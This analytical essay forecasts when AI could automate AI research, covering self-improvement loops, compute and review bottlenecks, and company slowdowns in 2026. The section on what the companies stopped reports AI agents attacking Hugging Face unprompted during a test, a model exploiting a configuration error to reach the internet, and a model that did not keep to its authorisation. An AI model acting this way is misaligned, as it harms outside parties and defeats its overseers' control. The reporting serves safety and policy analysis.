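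The same paper describes how a strong loop could stop early. Suppose AI is good at making code run faster on a chip, and existing code uses half of the chip's capacity. That code can become at most twice as fast, however capable the AI is. The rapid gains would end there unless AI also got better at other kinds of improvement. Progress could also speed up in "narrow" abilities, such as optimising algorithms, without speeding up as much in the broad abilities that most jobs need. Like Tom Reed's argument about contact with the real world, this is a reason the step from a SAR to TED-AI could take longer.

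### More AI researchers, or AI that can do more

In the simple growth equation, enough copies of a weak researcher can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies, for example, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's original work on GPT models. He therefore treats efficiency (the research output AI gets from a given amount of computing power) separately from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all).

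A self-sustaining acceleration needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, a company can run ever more AI researchers, but they have to wait for people to finish the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the number of AI researchers stays the same. For example, a thousand AI researchers that used to cover half of the tasks would have to cover nearly all of them.

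Tadepalli calculates a separate value of *r* for each. Efficiency at a fixed level of performance has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an *r* of 1.07 for efficiency. In the simple equation with λ = 0.6, this would only shorten ten doublings from 60 months to 53.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody outside the companies has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that research tasks vary in length in the same way as METR's test tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. Counting only the part of this growth due to software, he gets an *r* of 3.45 for capability.

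He then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. Both values were above 1 in 49% of the draws, and efficiency had the lower value in 80%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are too poor for a precise one. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust, since it depends only on which value is lower.

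Taken literally, the capability estimate looks very favourable to the one-year path. At the 131-day doubling time Tadepalli uses, people who do half of the research today would be doing only about 4% a year later. But this assumes that task length is what makes research hard for AI. OpenAI's data on its own research tasks give some reason to doubt that, and choosing a research question can be a short task that AI still does badly. A SAR arrives later if capability improves more slowly than he estimates. If he is right about both values, a SAR could arrive early without a rapid explosion afterwards.

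His model excludes one route to an explosion that the AI Futures Project considers important. It treats AI research taste far better than any human's only as more efficient work on a task, and it never reaches full automation. It also leaves out computing power for experiments.

### How long each round takes

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, but a company has to design, train and test each new model before using it. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the "generation time" and shows that it changes what kinds of growth are possible.

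If *r* = 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, efficiency in the continuous equation reaches infinity after about 90 months, though nobody expects that to happen literally. Ord proves that growth in separate rounds can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. If every round takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so efficiency stays finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each round may bring a larger percentage gain than the last.

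Ord thinks it very likely that rounds of self-improvement have a minimum length. Suppose the first round takes six months and each later one takes 10% less, but training and testing can't take less than three months. The rounds stop getting shorter after about 31 months. If each round continues to multiply capability by the same amount, progress then stops accelerating and settles into steady exponential growth at twice its original rate. It later slows as it approaches a limit such as the available training data or what present hardware can do.

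Some self-improvement loops stop producing gains almost immediately. For example, an agent can rewrite the software tools around its own model in seconds, then use the new tools to rewrite them again. Ord expects this to bring some gains and then stop helping, because the model itself hasn't changed. Repeating the process quickly doesn't help much when it can improve only a small part of the system.

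Davidson and Houlden tested a related problem in a version of their model where a company has to spend some of its software improvements on faster training, so that training doesn't hold back the rest of its research. Their results barely changed. Their disagreement with Ord is narrower than it looks, because training might get several times faster during the first year of a takeoff and only later reach a minimum time.

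When a SAR arrives depends more on the number of rounds of improvement than on whether growth could become infinite. If each round takes three months, about four fit between December 2026 and the end of 2027, and about 12 before the end of 2029. A one-year forecast therefore requires four rounds to close the remaining gap in research taste, unless much of the improvement comes from faster methods applied after the main training run. A three-year forecast leaves room for several rounds to go badly.

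*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) sets a limit on how quickly a self-sustaining loop can build up. It compares how much a small improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes further progress. If this ratio is above 1, the improvement leads to a larger one in later rounds. With a ratio of 1.2 and six months per round, the extra gain needs at least 1.9 years to double, no matter how much research a company does in parallel. With a ratio of 2, it could double in six months. A weak loop therefore has little time to speed up research by 2027 but considerably more by 2029.

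Burtsev also shows that rapid progress doesn't prove a loop is self-sustaining, because a company can speed up by spending more even while each improvement has less effect than the last. And a loop that has just become self-sustaining may look like ordinary progress at first. Anthropic's pace could have doubled with or without such a loop.

The companies might also sustain a loop together even if none could alone. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published methods or staff who change jobs. Their combined ratio is 1.1. Estimates for one company could then miss an acceleration across the industry, although secrecy about research methods would weaken that acceleration.

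### The missing measurements

Nearly all of these estimates come from years when people did most of the research. The estimates show how much progress came from hiring more people, and the models assume that AI labour will have a similar effect.

The most useful missing number is how quickly software efficiency improves inside the leading companies. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 24% for all his other inputs together. The estimates in his sources range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of his simulation runs with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85% of the runs in the fastest fifth. The estimates missing from METR's public report would help establish this rate.

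Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. They found no public data on the share spent on running agents. The best way to measure the loop would be a randomised trial that gives some teams a newer model and others an older one, then compares how much research they complete. Existing studies mostly compare work done with AI to work done without it, which doesn't show how much each further improvement adds.

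Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long each generation takes, especially the main training run and the reinforcement learning afterwards. This would show whether generations are getting shorter or each one is bringing a larger gain. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the easier option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would help very little, adding millions of AI researchers without more chips would probably help little too.

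## How far computing power and slow experiments limit the pace

METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. The finding, which The Indian Express quotes, covers algorithms, data, and computing power for both training and experiments. METR said it was "not confident" in its assessment because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, as Zvi points out.

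Twelve months from the end of METR's investigation is late October 2027. The finding therefore supports most of the one-year path but provides little evidence about 2028 or 2029. It also doesn't cover the time people spend checking AI's work, which may already be a bottleneck.

### The part that doesn't get faster

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

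1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Making 80% of the work 20 times faster makes the whole 4.2 times faster, and making 95% of it 20 times faster makes the whole 10.3 times faster. In the 80% case, even infinitely fast AI would only raise the overall speedup to 5 times, because the other fifth of the work still takes as long as before. Halving the time for that fifth would do more, raising the speedup from 4.2 to 7.1 times.

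Critics of *AI 2027* have called the scenario a bet against this law. Suppose building a better model involves 200 activities, and AI is vastly better than people at 190 of them but no help with the other ten. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research can't go more than 100 times as fast. The later stages of *AI 2027* assume speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 times.

Defenders of the scenario reply that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would leave no research tasks that still depend on people, since it has to match the best human researchers at essentially everything the research needs. That is a fair reading of the definition, though some critics had imagined a system with much narrower skills. On the broad reading, Amdahl's law limits the pace of progress towards a SAR, while people still do some of the work, but not the pace afterwards. Sceptics would then do better to challenge the estimate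 that getting from a superhuman coder to a SAR would take only about four years of human work.

Amdahl's law can also be used to check Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that the superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast and software research 5 times as fast. By the law alone, coding would have to take up 81% of research time. If it takes up half, research would become only about twice as fast. To make it 5 times as fast, researchers would also have to change how they work once code takes almost no time to write, for example by writing better tools for each experiment.

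Even a SAR has to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. Defenders answer that better judgement gets more out of each chip. One of them guesses that the best employee at an AI company uses computing power about ten times as well as the median employee. An AI ahead of the best employee by twice that gap would use it 100 times as well as the best employee does. The figure of 100 deserves little weight, because it extrapolates a guess far beyond the human range. But the effect is real. TasteVal measured a small version of it, finding that Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert.

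### How easily labour can replace computing power

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If research labour and computing power have equal weight, research output is

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is research labour, and both start at 1. When the elasticity σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If computing power stays fixed, output can't rise above 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its starting level. That limit is 2 times the starting level when σ is 0.5 and 16 times when σ is 0.8. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, which keeps rising without limit as labour grows.

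| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |

Anthropic staff claim an uplift of about 12. Around that level, an elasticity of 0.8 gives nearly the same result as an elasticity of 1, but with 1,000 times the labour the two results differ by a factor of almost four. Unless the elasticity is very low, it therefore matters much more for what happens after a SAR than for whether one arrives in 2027.

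An elasticity as low as 0.5 is already hard to reconcile with METR's report. Cotra calculated that Anthropic's software must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour alone could at most double the pace, so Anthropic would also have needed unusually fast growth in computing power for experiments.

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in other industries tend to be low. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a range of estimates that would limit software progress to between 2 and 100 times its current speed. The elasticity for American manufacturing is about 0.7, and Epoch AI had argued that a value this low would end a software explosion before efficiency improved tenfold.

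Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research. Factory data usually cover about a twofold change in the ratio of workers to machines, while an intelligence explosion could change the ratio of AI labour to chips by a factor of thousands. The data also count workers but don't measure how good they are. In one survey, eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the company's best, and the median answer was 6 times.

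Most important, the scarce input is experiments, and better software can increase the number a company runs on the same chips. If it triples the number of useful experiments, *K* in the formula triples, and so does the limit. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit rises from 2 to 6.

Forethought's most likely range for the elasticity is 0.83 to 1, but it gave only a 10–40% chance that software alone would raise effective computing power for training 100,000-fold in less than a year. A company needs a far smaller increase to get to a SAR, so someone who puts the chance of a 100,000-fold increase near 10% could still accept the one-year path.

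### Why data from AI companies don't settle it

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor from data on AI companies. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations. If a company buys much more computing power per employee when chips become cheap relative to wages, computing power and labor are probably easy to substitute for each other.

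One estimate, which measures computing power directly, puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power at 2.58. Each time wages doubled relative to the price of computing, companies used about six times as much research compute per employee. This would make labour and chips good substitutes, so computing power would not limit the speed-up.

Their alternative model counts experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs. Its estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

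The models give different results because chips got cheaper while the largest AI models got bigger. Suppose the price of computing halves, but the largest training run uses eight times as much computing. An experiment at 1% of that size now costs four times as much. Wages rose more slowly than the cost of such experiments, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. They were switching to the cheaper input if they wanted computing power in general. But if they wanted large experiments, they kept paying for an input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they had no good replacement.

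The data can't show which of these the companies wanted. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The large-experiment model uses training compute to explain research compute per employee, so the strong link it finds partly results from that assumption. The assumption also holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot.

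Another argument against the large-experiment model is that, according to Forethought, the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen significantly over ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips. If large experiments were as essential as the model implies, software progress should have slowed.

Still, the two models lead to opposite conclusions about an explosion. With an elasticity above 1, an explosion depends on the returns to research, as usual. With an elasticity below 1, it would also require improvements to get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

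Whitfill had also become convinced that more data of this kind wouldn't help much. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue for testing the assumptions directly. They start from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025, when its spending on computing rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort roughly tripled each year. Software efficiency also roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of effort produced roughly one doubling of efficiency.

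In an explosion driven by software alone, though, only the labour third of that effort would keep growing, so the returns fall to a third of their previous value, about 0.3. Even the most favourable central estimate for language models, 1.89, falls to about 0.6, well below the level at which progress sustains its own acceleration. This calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, and the returns would be lower still if the inputs were strong complements.

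Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much progress each group makes. If researchers with a tenth of the chips made half as much progress, for example, chip shortages would matter much less than if they made a tenth as much. Other experiments could test whether methods found on small models still work on large ones. But testing this at the largest scale requires a training run that only a few companies can afford, and they have little reason to publish the result.

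### Chips for experiments

When AI writes code quickly, more ideas are ready to test, but they have to wait for the same chips. A company can shorten the wait by testing ideas on smaller models, stopping hopeless experiments early, or choosing better ones to begin with. Old experiments also need much less computing power over time. Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on its basic training measure fell 700-fold in seven years.

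Small experiments can't replace all large ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past advances, which found that the largest ones needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. A company that tested only small models could reject its best idea because the benefit appears only in larger ones. Researchers may have relied on large experiments partly out of habit, since those with plenty of chips had less reason to look for tests that needed less computing power. But AI would have to find such tests before it could rely on them.

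Another option is to move chips to research from elsewhere. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, published on 28 November, Tadepalli (2026) estimates how much this could have contributed at Anthropic. He uses Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast with the same chips, and 4.8 times as fast with twice the chips. Tadepalli infers, without internal figures, that experiment compute grew in proportion to uplift. If so, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, whereas METR guesses 80%.

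If he is right, METR may have seen no shortage because Anthropic was giving its AI researchers more chips. That can't go on indefinitely. At the ratio Whitfill and Wu assumed, doubling research compute without buying more chips would take a third of those used for training, and doubling it again would take the rest.

A shortage of compute for experiments can slow research within one year, though it probably won't stop it. It would limit the three-year path more seriously if uplift kept growing faster than the supply of chips, or if the remaining improvements could only be found in large experiments.

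### Training runs that take months

More chips don't help much when researchers need one result before they can begin the next step. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments. The longest wait is for a large training run, which takes three months or more.

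Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that better algorithms could progressively shorten training runs. If training efficiency triples, a three-month run needs only one month to produce the same model. But a company could instead use the gain to train a better model in three months, or a somewhat better one in two.

Companies can also overlap their training runs and keep improving a model after its main training. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training roughly a month or two apart, in July, August–September and September–October 2026. But an overlapping run starts before the previous one ends, so it can't use everything learned from that run.

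Training time matters most in the next year, when one failed run could delay a SAR until 2028. It is unlikely to determine whether a SAR arrives by 2029, unless every important improvement requires a completely new large model.

### Data and feedback from the real world

A shortage of good data could slow progress even if a company had plenty of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite some researchers who expect high-quality data to run short and others who argue that most algorithmic progress gets more out of the data a company already has. Ho and Whitfill think an explosion is less likely if better data caused most past improvements, because AI researchers would then need a continuing supply of data as well as better algorithms.

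For coding and mathematics, AI can produce new exercises and check the answers. That gets harder when the answer depends on events outside the company. An AI can test a thousand versions of a program overnight, but learning whether people still find an assistant useful after six months takes six months. It could use quicker signals, such as how users react in the first week, though these are sometimes misleading.

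AI research needs relatively little of this slow feedback, so a lack of data is unlikely to prevent a SAR within a year. Over three years it could matter more, particularly if research taste improves only through long projects with real outcomes.

### People checking the work

Of the bottlenecks, review has the clearest evidence from ordinary software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Assuming the 180% were typical, Amdahl's law would explain the smaller increase if writing code made up about 36% of the work of producing a release.

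Slow review is only one possible explanation. Some of the extra code may have been less useful, and teams may have spent the time on improvements that didn't lead to more releases. The comparison also doesn't measure AI research, where one useful result can matter more than hundreds of releases. Still, it shows that a large increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in finished work.

If agents at an AI company produced ten times as many experiments but researchers could check only three times as many, most results would either wait or go unchecked. Automated tests and AI reviewers would help with routine cases, leaving people to check surprising results and changes that could do serious damage.

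Human review already limits the pace of research, and it will probably become a tighter limit before it eases. A company could remove this limit immediately by letting agents act on unchecked results, whereas it can't do the same with a shortage of chips. But an unnoticed mistake can then send many later experiments in the wrong direction. By definition, a company wouldn't need people to judge a SAR's research, although it might still want them to check it for other reasons. Human review therefore limits the pace mainly before a SAR exists, and is one reason to expect the last part of the one-year path to take longer.

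### Chips and electricity

Having more chips makes all the other workarounds easier. AI researchers need chips both to run on and for their experiments, and these uses compete with training and serving paying customers. A company that used all its chips to run millions of AI researchers would have none left for their experiments.

OpenAI's spending on computing has grown 3.7-fold a year, which shows how quickly companies have been expanding. Cunningham and colleagues warn that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may constrain further expansion. Factories, power supplies and data centres take far longer to build than software takes to improve, so a SAR could not quickly remove this limit through intelligence alone.

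In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters both thought the growth of physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate significantly. They considered improvements made after a model's main training the most likely to speed up. The experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029, and the superforecasters 8%. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had sped up without faster growth in training compute, which fits the forecast about physical computing power.

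Steady growth in compute is enough for either path, but slower growth could delay a SAR by years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that time horizons have grown steadily because research compute has. In its slowdown scenario, AI that can complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is longer for harder tasks and higher success rates.

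Those dates predate the latest evidence, and time horizons have recently grown faster than the paper's baseline implies. The relationship it assumes between compute and time horizons is still useful. Under that relationship, if the time horizon doubles every three months while research compute grows fourfold a year, cutting compute growth to twofold a year would make each doubling take six months.

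A slowdown of this kind would have to begin almost immediately to prevent a SAR in 2027. METR saw no sign of one at Anthropic, and most of the computing power that companies will use in the first half of 2027 must already exist or be under construction. The three-year path leaves time for electricity shortages or a fall in investment to have their full effect. AI's own contribution to research might make up for some of the lost chips, but how much it would make up for depends on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu couldn't estimate precisely.

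## Deliberate slowdowns

A company with enough chips and capable agents can still choose to go slower. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Zvi makes his forecast on a similar condition.

The condition keeps politics out of their estimate of technical progress. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a SAR (make it pursue the goals its developers intend). If they persuade enough people, no SAR will arrive in 2027, and their forecast will look wrong even if it was right about the technology.

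A prediction that allows for deliberate slowdowns needs an estimate of how likely one is and how long it would last, which will almost always move the date later. But a slowdown doesn't excuse every miss. If 2028 ends without a SAR, a two-week pause can't be the reason. The trend behind the forecast also already includes a short pause at Anthropic, because METR's data on the company run through October 2026.

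### What the companies stopped in 2026

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
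| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

The summer pauses followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Anthropic then disclosed less severe incidents involving its own models.

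PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its own standards. The Russian magazine Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that research continued at a smaller scale. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of the most capable models, and this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the models themselves. A company with a fixed number of chips could then run about 17% less of the monitored work, and this reduction continues after a pause ends.

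The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, and barred internet access. Training resumed after 11 days, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

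Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The last pause in the table, Anthropic's, is still under way. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and protect the model better against theft (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from areas such as pretraining and reinforcement learning to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others (Mynavi News, 2026, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*). Moving these staff could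 slow Anthropic for longer than the six-week delay does.

Outsiders can't check the delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks refining them anyway. This is possible, since three unreleased models finished training between July and October. But Anthropic had already told investors in a filing on 26 October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the company probably did delay something.

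### Holding back a release

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept the model from customers, but this doesn't by itself delay a SAR, which can exist inside a company without being released. An unreleased model can still write code and plan experiments for its successor. Someone who follows only public releases could see few new models for half a year while research inside the companies speeds up.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the same distinction, counting limits on computing power or AI-assisted research as slowing development, but not longer safety testing before release. Release delays mostly affect the companies that are behind. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is about 6–7 months behind American AI and would be 13–14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely, for example by training on the output of American models. If American companies held each model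 back for six more months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less progress to learn from.

For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable. The company can use it immediately for safety and security research. This new waiting period is roughly the reverse of a release delay, because it restricts the company's own use of the model. Amodei calls it a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

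### Who wants to slow down, and by how much

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets "pacing" as controlling when AI above a chosen capability level is developed, so holding back a finished model would not count.

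Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities, developers could use the time to greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. Adding one or two years to a September 2027 forecast moves it to September 2028 or 2029, so Amodei was in effect asking the industry to move from the one-year path toward the three-year path.

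In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He instead proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei doesn't say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country and company. His answer matters because an agreement with China would remove only the first of his three objections.

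On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The proposal sets no dates, so a threshold might cause no delay if the safeguards were ready, or a delay of years if nobody could make them work.

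Christiano, who expects much faster progress within the next year or two, thinks companies should probably slow down now. He would keep the slowdown going until security, governance and risk management are good enough to let people slow down later, when it matters most.

### What works against a slowdown

METR found that Anthropic's pace had about doubled over the year in which Amodei called for slowing down. His essay came out on 12 September, near the end of the period METR studied, and the pretraining delay began after METR had finished. The finding therefore shows how much Anthropic had sped up before anyone tried to slow it down, not that Anthropic ignored him. A company that cut its pace by a quarter after such a speedup would still be moving about 1.4 times as fast as before October 2025.

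A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay can use up much of a lead. OpenAI said that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable safety standards. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that a race for customers and investors is a reason not to let AI companies regulate themselves. Independent evaluators inside the companies could help rivals trust each other. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them, but Zvi finds that the companies haven't given the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

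The usual objection to a national slowdown is that China would catch up. If American companies stopped for six months and Chinese companies kept their pace, a lead of 6–7 months would almost disappear. ChinaTalk thinks the actual loss would be smaller, because Chinese companies would have less to copy and are short of chips. It expects limits on American computing power or AI-assisted research to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

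A slowdown could hurt or help investors. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* describes better models as one of two main sources of demand for computing power, so a real slowdown would threaten the boom in data centres. Invesco doubts that the companies are serious about one. Slower development could be profitable for an AI company, though. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27% went to serving paying customers, according to the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). The rest paid for research, training, free users and other expenses. Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't even use the newest models. So shareholders may be less of an obstacle to a slowdown than they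 seem, at least until a rival releases a much better model.

President Trump said in September that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press, and the accord he signed with AI companies that month is voluntary. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. But a law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so a government slowdown in early 2027 is unlikely.

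### What six months would change

Suppose every company that could build a SAR pauses from January to June 2027. One forecaster had expected a SAR in September 2027 and another in June 2029. If everything stops, including the purchase of new chips, both dates move six months later. The first forecast moves from the one-year path to the three-year path, and the second moves to December 2029, the end of the three-year path, while a forecast of 2040 barely changes.

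Companies that stop only their large training runs can recover some of the lost time. If a company's computing power kept growing 3.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's spending has, it would almost double during a six-month pause, and a planned three-month run would then take about seven weeks. Small experiments during the pause would also produce better methods. Amodei expects this kind of research to recover some, but by no means all, of Anthropic's six-week delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If companies recovered half of a six-month pause, the net delay would be three months.

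They could instead stop using AI for research while people carry on. The time lost would then depend on how much AI was helping. METR estimates that Anthropic works at 1.9 times its old pace and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would fall to about 1.18 times the old one, so six months of work would achieve what now takes 3.7 months, a loss of 2.3 months. A three-year forecaster who puts the current pace at 1.4 times the old one, with AI causing half of the increase, would expect to lose less than one month.

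| What stops for six months | September 2027 becomes | June 2029 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All development, including growth in computing power | March 2028 | December 2029 |
| Large training runs, if companies recover half the time | December 2027 | September 2029 |
| AI-assisted research | late November 2027 | July 2029 |
| Public releases | September 2027 | June 2029 |

These figures are rough because they assume a steady pace before and after the pause. Stopping AI-assisted research later would cause a longer delay. If AI had raised the pace to 4 times the old rate and people alone could still manage 1.18 times that rate, the same six-month pause would delay progress by more than four months. This supports Christiano's view that the ability to slow down later is especially valuable.

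A pause by one company would have less effect on when the first SAR arrives. If the leader would reach SAR in September 2027 and its closest rival in December, a six-month pause by the leader would delay the first SAR by only three months. The Anthropic delay is shorter than that three-month lead. Even if it set progress back by the full six weeks, a September 2027 forecast would move only to late October or early November of that year.

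A permanent speed limit could matter more than a single pause, because it would apply to every round of improvement. Without one, four three-month rounds could fit in before the end of 2027. Anthropic's 14-day wait would add eight weeks to those four rounds. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would lengthen each round to five or six months, leaving room for only two rounds by the end of 2027 and six or seven by the end of 2029. In practice, the waits would slow progress less than this, because companies could keep using their older models for research during each one.
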